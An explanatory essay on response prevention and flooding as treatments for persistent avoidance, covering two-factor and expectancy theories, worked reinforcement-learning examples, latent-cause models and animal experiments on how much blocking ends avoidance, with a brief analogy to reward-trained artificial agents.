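# Response prevention and flooding as treatments for persistent avoidance, and their analogue in AI training

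## Why avoidance persists and what it means to block it

Response prevention and flooding are procedures for ending avoidance that no longer serves a purpose. Both keep the learner in a situation it would otherwise leave. Psychologists have used them on laboratory animals and on people with phobias and obsessions.

*Safety out of control* (2016) describes the typical avoidance experiment, in which a rat sits in a box with two compartments. A tone sounds, and some seconds later a shock comes through the floor unless the rat has run to the other side. After enough trials, the rat runs at nearly every tone and seldom feels a shock. If the experimenter then disconnects the shock, nothing changes in the rat's experience, because it still runs when the tone sounds and no shock comes. To find out that the shock has gone, the rat would have to stay put during the tone, which it has learned not to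 do.

Most avoidance is sensible. It becomes a problem only when it continues without real danger and does some harm. *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders* (Dymond, 2019) gives hand-washing as an example. Washing before a meal lowers the risk of infection, but people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash far more than is needed to prevent it. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient called Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone who went in was very well dressed and that people would mock her looks. As long as she stayed away, she could not see what the customers wore. In therapy she stood outside a coffee shop for an hour, out of view, and wrote down what people had on. Most wore casual clothes, and she began to go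 in.

### The basic terms

An avoidance response is an action that prevents an expected aversive outcome. In animal work the outcome is usually a shock, called the unconditioned stimulus (US). The cue that used to come before it is the warning signal, or conditioned stimulus (CS). An escape response, by contrast, takes the learner away from something unpleasant that has already begun.

In active avoidance the learner has to do something, such as jump a barrier when a light comes on, whereas in passive avoidance it has to hold back. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard passive avoidance task for rats, which relies on their preference for the dark. The experimenter puts a rat in a brightly lit compartment, opens the door to a dark one and gives a shock when the rat goes through. Later, the rat often stays in the light.

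The simplest way to try to end avoidance is ordinary extinction, in which the experimenter switches the outcome off but keeps presenting the warning signal and leaves the learner free to respond. Response prevention also blocks the response. *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (2025) describes an example. After five days of avoidance training in a two-chamber box, the experimenters confined each animal to one chamber with a transparent plexiglass divider and played the warning signal 15 times, for 15 seconds each, without shock. On later days they removed the divider and played the signal 30 times, still without shock, while the animals could run between the chambers. These later sessions test the treatment, because a lack of avoidance shows very little when the divider makes avoidance impossible.

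Flooding is prolonged exposure to the feared situation at full strength. Exposure with response prevention (ERP) is the first-line treatment for adult OCD in England, according to Moutoussis and colleagues. In ERP, patients agree to enter feared situations gradually and to refrain from what they usually do there to try to ward off harm. The blocking depends on the patient's consent and effort rather than a physical barrier, and Dymond warns that patients may keep avoiding in small ways that a therapist doesn't notice.

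### Mowrer's two-factor theory

Early researchers thought avoidance was a Pavlovian conditioned reflex. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs flexed a leg at a cue that had come before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome that had come before food. Krypotos and colleagues explain why the comparison failed. Flexing a leg is a voluntary movement that the experimenter had chosen, and it cancelled the shock, whereas Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not. So avoidance looked more like instrumental (or operant) learning, in which animals learn an action through its consequences.

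But when a rat avoided the shock, nothing happened. Nothing happens to a rat most of the time, so it is hard to see how this could reward one particular movement. Behaviourists of the period were also unwilling to explain a movement by a shock that had not occurred.

The American psychologist O. H. Mowrer got round this in the 1940s by finding a consequence that did occur. His theory has two factors because it combines two kinds of learning:

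1. **Fear conditioning.** On the early trials the rat has not yet learned to run, so the shock follows the tone. After some of these pairings the tone alone frightens the rat.
2. **Reward by relief.** The frightened rat moves about and at some point crosses to the other side. In the apparatus of the time, crossing either turned the signal off or took the animal away from it. The rat's fear then drops, and the drop rewards the crossing, so that the rat crosses more readily at the next tone.

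On this theory the rat is running away from the tone. It also misses the shock, but Mowrer regarded that as a by-product.

The theory strongly influenced therapy. It underlies the advice that patients stay in a feared situation until their fear subsides, since leaving at the peak would reward leaving. However, Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether they stopped while their fear was high or low. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026), Mowrer's basic ideas still guide analyses of avoidance.

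### Why the avoidance ought to stop

Mowrer's theory has a problem once the rat avoids well. On each successful crossing, the tone sounds and no shock comes, which is how experimenters extinguish a conditioned fear. Joseph LeDoux and colleagues, whom Dymond quotes, wrote that "every trial is an extinction trial once avoidance is fully acquired". Fear of the tone should therefore fade. With less fear to drive the running and less relief to reward it, the rat should slow down and, if the shock is off, eventually stop.

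Avoidance often persists after the danger is gone. In a 1953 experiment by Richard Solomon and colleagues, dogs that had learned to avoid a shock by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned the shock off for good. Hofmann and Hay (2018), in *Rethinking Avoidance*, point out that conditioned fear of the signal does fade, as Mowrer's theory predicts, but the avoidance continues. This is a problem for the theory because if fear drives avoidance, an animal that has lost most of its fear should stop avoiding.

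Other findings also count against the theory. Rats learn to postpone shocks that arrive at fixed intervals without a warning signal, so they seem to have no signal to escape. Defenders have replied that the passage of time can itself serve as a signal. Animals also learn to avoid when their response leaves the warning signal on, which is harder to explain if the reward is escape from the signal. These objections concern how avoidance starts, but the important one for ending it is that avoidance can outlast the fear.

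### The expectancy account

In 1973 Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that the learner acts on what it expects. The rat expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it runs, and it prefers no shock, so it runs. Each safe crossing confirms that running is safe but gives it no evidence about staying, so it continues to believe that staying is dangerous. Response prevention tests that belief by making the rat stay, expecting a shock that never comes. In 2006 Peter Lovibond extended the account by making expectation the source of fear as well, which explains why a calm avoider can become frightened again when someone blocks its way out. Seligman and Johnston could not explain this because they had not specified how fear and expectation are related.

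The disagreement with Mowrer is about whether the rat learns anything about the tone when it hears the tone, runs, and gets no shock. The expectancy account explains persistence better, but it also has limits. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance can slow the loss of a false belief but cannot strengthen it, so some other process has to explain how a phobia grows.

The account also suggests that fear survives because the animal keeps avoiding after the shock has stopped, and that past avoidance should do little harm once the animal can no longer avoid. Some recent evidence fits this. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024), some rats could avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform, while each of their partners received the same signals and shocks but could not control them. In one of the experiments, the researchers then removed the platform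 and presented the signal without shock. They had expected the former avoiders to lose their fear faster, but a history of avoidance made no significant difference.

Avoidance may also persist because it has become a habit. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (2022) distinguishes two patterns among animals that keep avoiding after extinction training. In some cases, fear persists along with the avoidance. This is more common when the animals could avoid during the training, because they had fewer chances to learn that the signal had become harmless. In other cases, the fear has gone but the avoidance remains, possibly as a habit that the signal triggers directly. Hofmann and Hay favour adding habit to Mowrer's theory as a third factor. They cite evidence that animals need the amygdala, a brain region central to conditioned fear, to learn active avoidance but not to perform it after long training.

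If some avoidance is habit, response prevention may be less effective than the expectancy account implies. A learner that runs because it expects a shock has a reason to stop once it discovers that none is coming. A habit no longer depends on that expectation, so correcting the expectation may not end it. Blocking might weaken a habit in some other way, but that would need separate evidence.

### Dymond's four procedures

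Researchers have used the phrase "extinction of avoidance" for procedures that teach quite different things. Dymond reviewed research on active avoidance only, in people, and proposed four names for these procedures based on whether the experimenter withholds the aversive outcome or makes it unavoidable, and whether the response is free or blocked. The last column of the table shows what the learner can find out from each procedure if the expectancy account is right.

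| Dymond's name | Aversive outcome | Avoidance response | What the learner can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US extinction | Withheld | Free | Nothing new, as long as it responds every time |
| US extinction + response prevention | Withheld | Blocked | The outcome no longer follows the signal |
| Unavoidable aversive event | Comes regardless | Free | The response no longer works |
| Unavoidable aversive event + response prevention | Comes regardless | Blocked | The outcome still follows the signal |

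US extinction is ordinary extinction. Its entry in the last column would be different under Mowrer's theory, because each avoided trial would teach the learner that the signal is harmless.

Two of the names contain the words "response prevention", but the term normally means the version that withholds the outcome. Only that version lets the learner find out that the danger has gone. If the experimenter blocks the response but keeps giving shocks, the learner has good reason to stay afraid. Dymond reports that in a 2017 experiment by Emily Boeke and colleagues, this combination led to stronger skin-conductance reactions to both old and new threats than a procedure that withheld the shock and left avoidance possible. Blocking makes the learner face the situation as it now is, so it helps only if the danger has gone.

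Avoidance can also end when the animal is free to respond but the aversive event happens anyway. The rat stops running because running no longer prevents the event. Dymond points out that the fear can remain in such cases, so an observer who counted only the rat's crossings would see a success and miss the remaining fear.

"Flooding" is also ambiguous. Dymond uses it to mean extinction with response prevention, a usage that goes back at least to a 1970 review by Morrie Baum with both terms in its title. Clinicians usually use it to mean intense, prolonged exposure. A rat shut in with the full warning signal fits both definitions. A patient with OCD who touches a slightly dirty door handle and does not wash afterwards is practising response prevention, but few clinicians would call it flooding.

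How researchers measure the result matters as much as what they call the procedure. Dymond recommends recording attempts to avoid throughout, including during the blocked phase. In one human experiment, the researchers "blocked" avoidance by removing the on-screen cue that it was available. Participants could still make the response, but nobody recorded whether they did. The test after the block can also mislead. In the plexiglass experiment, running did not turn off the warning signal after the divider was removed. On Mowrer's theory, running then brought no relief, so the animals might have run less even if they had not learned that the signal was safe.

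The first question is whether blocking removes avoidance or only interrupts it. If it removes avoidance, the behavior should not return when avoiding is possible again, after time has passed, or in a different place. It also matters whether the fear goes away.

Artificial agents that learn from rewards and penalties may also persist in avoidance. In one common design, the actor-critic model, a "critic" learns how good or bad each situation is and an "actor" learns what to do about it. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) notes that such models combine elements of two-factor theory and the expectancy account. An agent of this kind may give up an action after a few penalties and then collect no further evidence about it, even if the penalty has since disappeared. This is passive avoidance, and a barrier can't prevent it because the agent avoids the penalty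 by not acting. Trainers would have to make the agent take the penalized action, or have it learn from cases in which some other process took it. The question is whether this would correct the agent's estimate of the penalty, as a closed door can correct a rat's expectation of shock, and whether the correction would last.

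## The theory of what a blocked learner finds out

Whether a closed door can correct a rat's expectation of shock depends on how the rat stores that expectation and what changes it. The simplest model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards and penalties. The learner keeps one number for each action, an estimate of how well the action will turn out. After taking the action, it moves the number part of the way towards what happened:

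Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Q is the estimate, r is the reward or penalty that followed, and a is the learning rate, a fraction between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. If the learner doesn't take an action, its estimate for that action does not change.

### A worked example

Suppose a rat hears the tone and can either cross to the other side or stay. Crossing takes effort, which gives a reward of −1, and the rat's estimate for crossing is also −1. Staying used to bring a shock, so its estimate for staying is −10. The experimenter has since disconnected the shock, and staying is now worth +1, perhaps because there is food on that side. The learning rate is 0.2.

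A rat that always takes the action with the higher estimated value compares −1 for crossing with −10 for staying, and crosses. It gets the −1 it expected, so neither estimate changes, and it makes the same comparison at the next tone. It could keep crossing for the rest of its life, ending every trial 2 points worse off than if it had stayed.

Now the experimenter closes the door. On the first blocked trial the prediction error is 1 − (−10) = 11. A fifth of that is 2.2, so the estimate for staying rises to −7.8. Each further trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after n blocked trials

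Q = 1 − 11 × 0.8^n

| Blocked trials | Estimate for staying, starting from −10 | Starting from −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −50 |
| 5 | −2.6 | −15.7 |
| 7 | −1.3 | −9.7 |
| 8 | −0.8 | −7.6 |
| 14 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| 15 | +0.6 | −0.8 |

After 8 trials, staying looks better to the rat than crossing. If the experimenter then opens the door, the rat will choose to stay and keep learning.

If the experimenter opens the door after 5 trials, the estimate is about −2.6. The rat crosses again, and the estimate remains at −2.6 however long the shock stays off. An observer would conclude that the treatment had done nothing, although it had removed two thirds of the error. Three more blocked trials would complete the treatment.

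A rat that starts from −50 needs 15 trials. Its fear is five times as bad, but it needs less than twice as many trials, because under this rule the error halves about every three trials, whatever its size. The number of trials also depends on how many points the rat loses by crossing. If it lost 3 points, 5 blocked trials would be enough for the rat that starts from −10, and if it lost more than 10, that rat would stay even without a door. This may be relevant to the rats that could step onto a platform to avoid a shock. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* suggests that their earlier avoidance did no harm because it had a realistic drawback.

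A learner can also find things out by occasionally acting at random. Suppose the rat picks at random between its two actions on 5% of trials. It then stays on 2.5% of trials, so it needs about 320 trials to stay 8 times, compared with 8 trials when the door is closed.

Learners can get stuck like this without ever receiving a penalty. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. Both estimates start at zero, so the agent picks at random. The action it tries then looks better than the other, and an agent that always takes the better-looking action repeats it forever, even if it is the one worth 0.1. The paper's remedy adds a bonus of C/(N + 1)^M to each estimate, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and the designer sets C and M. An untried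 action gets a large bonus, so the agent tries it. This works for new actions but is less suited to actions that used to be bad. A rat that has stayed and been shocked many times has a high N for staying, and turning off the shock does not lower N, so the bonus for staying remains small.

### Blocking an action and forcing its alternative

The closed door works in this example because the rat has only two options. Suppose it could also climb onto a ledge, which would lose it 3 points. With the door closed, it compares −3 with −10 and climbs. Its estimate for staying remains at −10, and when the door opens it goes back to crossing. To get the rat to stay, the experimenter would have to block every action that looks better to it than staying.

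Blocking is weaker still when the learner fears an action rather than a place. A rat that freezes behind a closed door stays in the place it fears, so it learns that no shock follows the tone. In the passive avoidance task, the rat was shocked for walking into the dark compartment. If it freezes in the light, it learns nothing about the dark, and closing other exits will not make it walk in. The experimenter would have to put it there, which is forcing the alternative rather than blocking the avoidance. Forcing also raises a problem with learners that store preferences for actions instead of estimates of their value, because it is less clear how an action they did not choose should affect those preferences.

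Similarly, a patient in ERP can do the exposure without the response prevention, for example by touching a dirty door handle through a sleeve. When no illness follows, the patient can credit the sleeve, and their estimate of the risk of touching the handle with a bare hand does not change.

Some learners can correct a belief without taking the feared action. Susie, the patient who avoided coffee shops, changed her mind by watching customers from outside. In Moutoussis and colleagues' terms, she had a model of the world, and she lowered her estimate of how likely a casually dressed customer was to be ridiculed. Going in then looked less risky. The update rule above cannot do this, because it changes an estimate only when the learner takes the action.

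Another problem is that the rat can tell whether the door is closed. Suppose it keeps separate estimates for staying with the door closed and with it open. Blocked trials change only the closed-door estimate. After a hundred of them, that estimate is close to +1 but the open-door estimate is still −10, so the rat crosses at the first tone after the door opens.

Real animals probably generalise somewhat between the two situations. If each blocked trial moved the open-door estimate at half the usual learning rate, the rat would need 17 blocked trials instead of 8. At a tenth of the usual rate, it would need 85. A barrier should therefore work better the less it changes the situation. *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* used a transparent plexiglass divider, so the animals could still see the other chamber, but they could tell the divider was there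 if they ran into it.

### The hot stove effect

In the worked example, the danger was real and then stopped. A learner can also form a false estimate through bad luck, without any change in the world. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either.

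If the first few tries of something go unusually well, the learner repeats it, and later tries bring the high estimate down to a realistic level. If the first few go unusually badly, the learner stops, and the low estimate remains. Learners are therefore too pessimistic on average. Denrell and March found that this bias works against risky and novel options in particular.

This can happen even when learners don't stop altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more; otherwise it draws one more. The expected overall average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because ten more draws dilute a lucky start much more than one more draw dilutes an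 unlucky one. The expected overall average is 1/6 after a first average of +1, but −2/3 after a first average of −1.

Denrell proves the same bias for the update rule in the worked example, provided that the learner samples more when its estimate is higher. A milder version affects even an ideal Bayesian learner, who weighs each piece of evidence correctly. Such learners' beliefs are correct on average, but most of these learners underestimate the payoff when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed. If a learner takes a plain average of its samples, the bias fades as samples accumulate, but it stops fading if the learner stops sampling.

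The bias arises because the learner's own estimate determines how much more evidence it collects. A plain average of a fixed number of draws is unbiased. Response prevention fixes the number in much the same way, since the experimenter decides how often the rat stays. Once the door opens, the rat decides again, and bad luck can return it to avoidance. Just after the eighth blocked trial, one outcome worse than about −1.6 would make crossing look better than staying. If the blocked trials had continued until the estimate was close to +1, only an outcome worse than −9 would do so. This is a reason to continue past the point where the learner first stops avoiding, although a single shock as bad as the original −10 would still undo the treatment.

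According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise learning weakens the hot stove effect, but it also makes learners persist with options that really are bad. In the worked example, slower learning would also delay the treatment. With a learning rate of 0.05, the rat would need 34 blocked trials.

### A model that divides the warning into steps

A real rat chooses repeatedly between crossing and staying, because the warning lasts for several seconds and the rat can cross at any point. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a 2008 model that divides this period into states about two seconds apart. State 1 begins when a light comes on, and the shock comes in state 6. Until then, the agent can jump to the safe side for a small penalty.

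The agent uses temporal-difference learning, which means that it updates its value for each state from its value for the next one. Leaving out refinements, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + a(r + V(s′) − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of the present state and V(s′) the value of the state that follows. The shock lowers the value of state 6. State 5 then becomes aversive because it leads to state 6, and over repeated trials the aversion spreads back to state 1.

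In the simulation, the agent first received shocks that it could not avoid. The modellers then simultaneously made jumping possible and switched off the shock. The agent still learned to jump, and was soon jumping from state 1. The animals in the corresponding experiment also learned to cross, getting faster over the first 20 trials even though the shock was off.

State 1 became less aversive because it now led to safety. States 2 to 6 remained aversive because the agent hardly ever reached them. So a calm avoider becomes frightened when someone blocks its escape, because it enters states whose old values have not been corrected.

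To simulate ERP, the modellers took away the jump, so the agent had to pass through all six states without a shock. They found that the treatment only had to improve the states enough to "unstick" the agent's decisions, even if they were not yet neutral. The agent could then learn the rest by itself.

In the worked example, 5 blocked trials didn't change the rat's behavior because it always takes the action that looks better. Suppose instead that it stays with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the gap between the two estimates. Before treatment the gap is 9, and the rat stays about once in 8,100 trials. After 5 blocked trials the gap is 1.6, and it stays about once in 6. Each safe stay narrows the gap further, so the rat would complete the remaining three visits in about 12 trials on average. A rat that picks an action at random on 5% of trials, and otherwise takes the better-looking one,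 would need about 120. The amount of treatment needed therefore depends on how the learner chooses when one action looks only somewhat worse than another.

The temporal-difference model also explains why avoidance can fade without any blocking. Occasionally the animal jumps a little late, from state 3 for example, and nothing bad happens. State 3 then looks less bad, so the animal waits that long more often. Over many trials it jumps later and later, until it is still there when the shock used to come. In the experiment the animals had reached this point after 270 trials without shock. The rat in the worked example could not learn this way because it had no option to stay briefly.

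Moutoussis and colleagues see this as a difficulty, because psychiatric disorders do not seem to wear off this way, and they show that it goes beyond one model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a situation is harmless, and that otherwise half of all visits will bring harm. By Bayes' rule, one uneventful visit raises the 10% to 18%, and five raise it to 78%. Uneventful visits can only raise the figure, unless the person gives the harmless explanation no chance.

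Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people may treat a safe outcome as a near miss. If a friend took Susie to a coffee shop and she became anxious, she might conclude that she had only just escaped humiliation. Under the update rule, she would score the visit as −10 even though nothing had happened, so the prediction error would be zero and repeated visits would not change her estimate. They proposed testing this hypothesis with a slot-machine task in which players narrowly miss large losses. If they are right, how patients interpret uneventful sessions matters as well as how many sessions they have.

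### A second memory beside the first

The explanation so far assumes that each safe trial corrects an existing estimate. A safe trial might instead be stored in a new memory, leaving the old one unchanged. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) proposes that animals group their experiences by hidden (latent) cause. When a tone that was always followed by a shock suddenly stops being followed by one, the animal may infer that a different cause is now at work. It then has a shock memory linked to the old cause and a safe memory linked to the new one.

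The animal learns about each cause with an error-correcting rule much like the one in the worked example. It changes the memory for a cause in proportion to the probability that the cause is active. To predict what will follow the tone, it averages the predictions for each cause, weighted by the same probabilities. It calculates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, starting from the assumptions that there are few causes and that a recently active cause is probably still active.

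In this theory, a prediction error changes a memory, but it is also evidence that a new cause has appeared. If the error is small, the animal attributes the trial to the old cause but has little to correct. If it is very large, the animal infers a new cause, and the shock memory hardly changes. Gershman and colleagues expect a "sweet spot" in between, where the error is large enough to change the memory but small enough that the animal still attributes the trial to the old cause.

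The larger errors of the rat that starts from −50 speed up learning under the simple update rule, but under the latent-cause theory they make the rat more likely to store the safe trials in a separate memory. This fits evidence that stronger fear memories are harder to change. A closed door makes a separate memory even more likely, since anything unexpected about the situation can suggest a new cause. Even if the rat did not start with separate estimates for open and closed doors, it can infer during treatment that blocked trials are a different kind of event.

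The theory also explains why fear returns after a delay. Gershman and colleagues assume that the prior probability of an old cause falls in inverse proportion to the time since it was last active. Suppose a rat has its shocks on one day and the same number of blocked, safe trials on the next. Its shock memory puts staying at −10 and its safe memory puts it at +1. Leaving aside the chance of a third cause, the numbers work out as follows:

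| Time since treatment | Probability of the old cause | Estimate for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | +0.6 |
| 1 day | 33% | −2.7 |
| 30 days | 49% | −4.4 |

With the value of crossing set at −1, the rat starts avoiding again about seven hours after treatment, even though nothing has happened to it in the meantime. In this calculation the old cause never becomes more probable than the new one, so the fear should not return in full. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few reports in which the fear seemed to return completely, which their theory cannot explain.

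Moutoussis and colleagues think something similar may happen to patients who improve in therapy but not at home. They call this overaccommodation. A patient who believes she is inadequate may have several successes in therapy and attribute them to the therapist. Her belief then survives, and she falls back on it when the therapist isn't there. They suggest measuring how readily people infer two causes instead of one when a cue is only sometimes punished, and they expect relapse to be more common among those who do.

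*A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) describes a model in which the learner forms a second memory without inferring causes. Cues and places have separate links to groups of neurons for fear and for safety. Safe trials strengthen only the link between the place and safety, which decays with time, while the link between the cue and fear does not decay. Fear therefore returns outside the treatment room, and eventually inside it too. Rajagopal and Polk predict that pairing the cue with a reward would give more lasting results, because the cue would then acquire its own link to something good.

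### Predictions that separate the accounts

These accounts differ about what happens once the barrier has gone, assuming that the learner had enough blocked trials to stop avoiding.

| Account | When the barrier goes | After a long wait | What should make the treatment last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate per action | Avoidance does not return | No change | More blocked trials |
| Separate estimates with and without the barrier | Avoidance returns at once | No change | Making the barrier hard to notice |
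| Latent causes | Avoidance may stay away at first | Avoidance partly returns | Keeping prediction errors small |
| Separate links for cue and place | Avoidance returns in other places | Avoidance returns in the same place too | Pairing the cue with a reward |

Another test is to give the animal a shock without the tone after treatment. Under the simple update rule, this cannot change the estimate for staying during the tone. Under the latent-cause theory, the shock suggests that the old cause is active again, so fear of the tone should return. Researchers have often observed this return, called reinstatement, after ordinary extinction of fear, which counts against the idea that the animal keeps a single estimate. The evidence on avoidance is less consistent. *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity* reports reinstatement of people's avoidance in one virtual-reality experiment but not in another with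 a different design.

The accounts also disagree about whether the shocks should stop all at once. If safe trials correct a single estimate, any shock during treatment can only slow that correction. Phasing the shocks out should work better if large prediction errors create a second memory. Researchers have tested this with rats that had no way to avoid the shock, so the results concern fear extinction and bear only indirectly on response prevention.

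*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analyses an earlier experiment of this kind. Rats received three pairings of tone and shock, and a day later they heard the tone 24 times. One group had no shocks during these trials. A second had increasingly rare shocks, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. A third had shocks that became more frequent before stopping, on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. Fear returned least in the group whose shocks had become rarer, both after 30 days and after reminder shocks.

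The latent-cause theory had inspired this experiment, but the original model could not reproduce the difference between the two groups that received shocks. Song and colleagues reproduced it by adding assumptions, including that animals give more weight to recent trials, as the simple update rule does, and that between sessions animals settle on the most probable way of dividing the trials among causes. Even then, the simulations matched the ranking of the groups better than the amounts of freezing. The researchers chose the assumptions after seeing the results, so the match supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have.

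In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a new way by gradually reducing the strength of the shock. They trained rats with shocks of 0.8 milliamps. After that, some rats received 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days, followed by the tone alone, while others heard only the tone. Two weeks later, the rats that had received the weaker shocks froze less at the tone than the others.

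In further experiments, rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order were not protected, and neither were rats that went straight to the weakest shock, so the benefit did not come merely from learning that the shock had become mild. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because most groups contained only eight rats and the difference sometimes appeared after a delay and sometimes only after a reminder shock. Still, a model with a single estimate gives no reason to expect any benefit. The results are also hard to reconcile with Rajagopal and Polk's model, in which each shock strengthens the link between the cue and fear.

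In the last two experiments, Kennedy and colleagues trained some rats in a different box from the one they used for extinction, or waited three weeks between training and extinction. In both cases, tapering the shocks did worse than stopping them all at once. This contradicted the model they were testing, in which only surprises about the shock lead to a new memory, but it fits versions of the theory in which a change of place or time can also lead to one.

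A barrier that first appears at the start of treatment also changes the animal's surroundings, so it may encourage a second memory in the same way. An experimenter could test this by keeping the barrier in the box, but open, from the first day of training for half of the animals and installing it only at treatment for the rest. If the latent-cause theory is right, avoidance should return less in the animals that were already familiar with the barrier.

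## Animal experiments on how fast blocked avoidance extinguishes

Researchers have tested response prevention on animals, mostly rats, since the early 1950s. To measure how fast it works, they usually unblock the avoidance response and count how many more trials the animal takes to meet a criterion for stopping, such as staying put on five trials in a row.

### Dogs and a glass barrier

One of the earliest tests was a 1953 experiment by Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne, which used a very strong shock on dogs. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, reports that under ordinary extinction the dogs kept jumping without any change for all 200 test trials. By about ten trials after training ended, they were jumping before the bodily signs of fear appeared, so relief from fear could hardly have rewarded the jump.

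Solomon and colleagues also tried blocking the dog's jumps with a sheet of glass between the two compartments, and shocking the dog for jumping. Each treatment often failed on its own, but the two together worked much better. Logan's *Laws of Learning* (2004), an index that gives most experiments a line or two, also lists blocking combined with punishment as the treatment that sped up extinction.

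Solomon reports in *Punishment*, a 1963 lecture, that animals commonly keep making an avoidance response when the experimenter punishes it with the same stimulus that trained it. A dog that learned to jump to avoid a shock, for example, may keep jumping into a shock. The response gets stronger at first and sometimes weakens after several punishments. Solomon describes a 1961 experiment by Carlsmith, who trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, and then punished them for running. The rats stopped sooner if the punishment was the stimulus they had not been trained with. This fits Mowrer's theory, in which a shock for jumping adds to the fear that drives the jumping.

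The expectancy account suggests why the barrier and the shock might work better together. The barrier can teach the dog that staying is safe, but the dog still expects jumping to be safe too, so if it finds jumping easy, it has little reason to stop. A dog given only the shock learns that jumping is dangerous but still believes that staying is dangerous too. Only a dog that has had both treatments has a clear reason to stay. This explanation came twenty years after the experiment, and a simpler possibility is that the dogs in the combined group did better because they received more treatment.

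Blocking did help in a later experiment. In *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1959), Carlson also trained dogs with a strong shock. According to Logan, the dogs stopped crossing the box sooner if they had been unable to cross for part of the extinction period. But speeding up extinction is a weaker result than ending avoidance that would otherwise have continued indefinitely.

### Rats and guinea pigs

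Also in 1953, Page and Hall reported a clearer success with rats. *Extinction of the avoidance response and fear reduction through second-order conditioning* (Riddle, 1976) describes the experiment. The rats learned to leave a white chamber for one with clear glass sides. Page and Hall then turned the shock off. They kept the door between the chambers shut during the first five trials for one group, while the other group could run from the start. The blocked rats needed significantly fewer trials to meet the extinction criterion. Logan reports that the door stayed shut for 10 seconds per trial, which would make about 50 seconds of blocking in all.

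Morrie Baum began a long series of similar experiments in 1966, using a box in which rats avoided shock by climbing onto a ledge. Blocking without shock again sped up extinction. In *Extinction of an avoidance response using response prevention (flooding)*, Baum and Higgins (1971) repeated the procedure with 36 female guinea pigs. Before ordinary extinction, some animals spent 15 minutes shut in the compartment where they had received shocks, and some spent 15 minutes in a neutral place. The rest went straight to extinction. The animals shut in the shock compartment stopped avoiding soonest. The neutral group controlled for delay, which can weaken avoidance by itself, as one of the rat experiments in Logan's index suggests.

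Riddle also ran an experiment that shows how modest the benefit of blocking can be. After a light came on and a door opened, rats had three seconds to leave a white compartment to avoid a shock. They learned to do this in about eight trials, with about six shocks. Riddle then turned off the shock and, for 12 of the rats, kept the door closed for 15 seconds on each of the first 20 trials. The door then opened as usual for the remaining trials, up to a total of 60. Eight of these 12 rats met the criterion for stopping, compared with five of the 12 that had been free to run throughout.

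A difference of three rats could easily arise by chance. But blocking probably had some effect, because the blocked rats had only 40 free trials in which to stop, compared with 60 for the others, and were also significantly slower to run. A third of the blocked rats still avoided after five minutes behind a closed door.

In Riddle's control group, five of 12 rats stopped avoiding on their own within 60 trials, whereas Solomon's dogs were still avoiding after 200. Most of the rat experiments therefore test whether blocking speeds up something that often happens anyway. The dogs are a better model of the avoidance that needs treatment, which doesn't stop on its own.

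### How much blocking is enough

The most systematic study of dose is *Extinction of avoidance in rats as a function of duration and number* (Schiff, Smith and Prochaska, 1972). They trained 15 groups of eight rats to avoid a shock in a runway, then blocked each group for 1, 5 or 12 trials while the warning signal was on. Each blocked trial lasted 0, 5, 10, 50 or 120 seconds. Excluding the three groups with 0 seconds, the totals are as follows.

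| Blocked trials | 5 s each | 10 s each | 50 s each | 120 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 10 s | 50 s | 120 s |
| 5 | 25 s | 50 s | 250 s | 600 s |
| 12 | 60 s | 120 s | 600 s | 1,440 s |

Extinction was faster with more trials and with longer trials, but the total time across trials mattered most. The design is good for showing this because some groups had the same total time divided differently. For example, one group had a single 120-second trial and another had 12 trials of 10 seconds.

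The simple update rule fits this finding poorly because it changes an estimate only once per trial. With the learning rate of 0.2 from the worked example, one blocked trial removes 20% of the rat's error and 12 trials remove 93%, however long each trial lasts. The two groups with 120 seconds should then have behaved very differently. The model that divides the warning into steps fits the result better because its learner updates every few seconds.

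The worked example does match the experiment by Schiff and colleagues in showing an abrupt change. According to Riddle, the biggest improvement in the experiment came between 25 and 50 seconds of total blocking, and more time added little. In the worked example, the rat's behavior changes between the fifth and the eighth blocked trial. But each group in the experiment had only eight rats, so exactly where the improvement occurred is uncertain.

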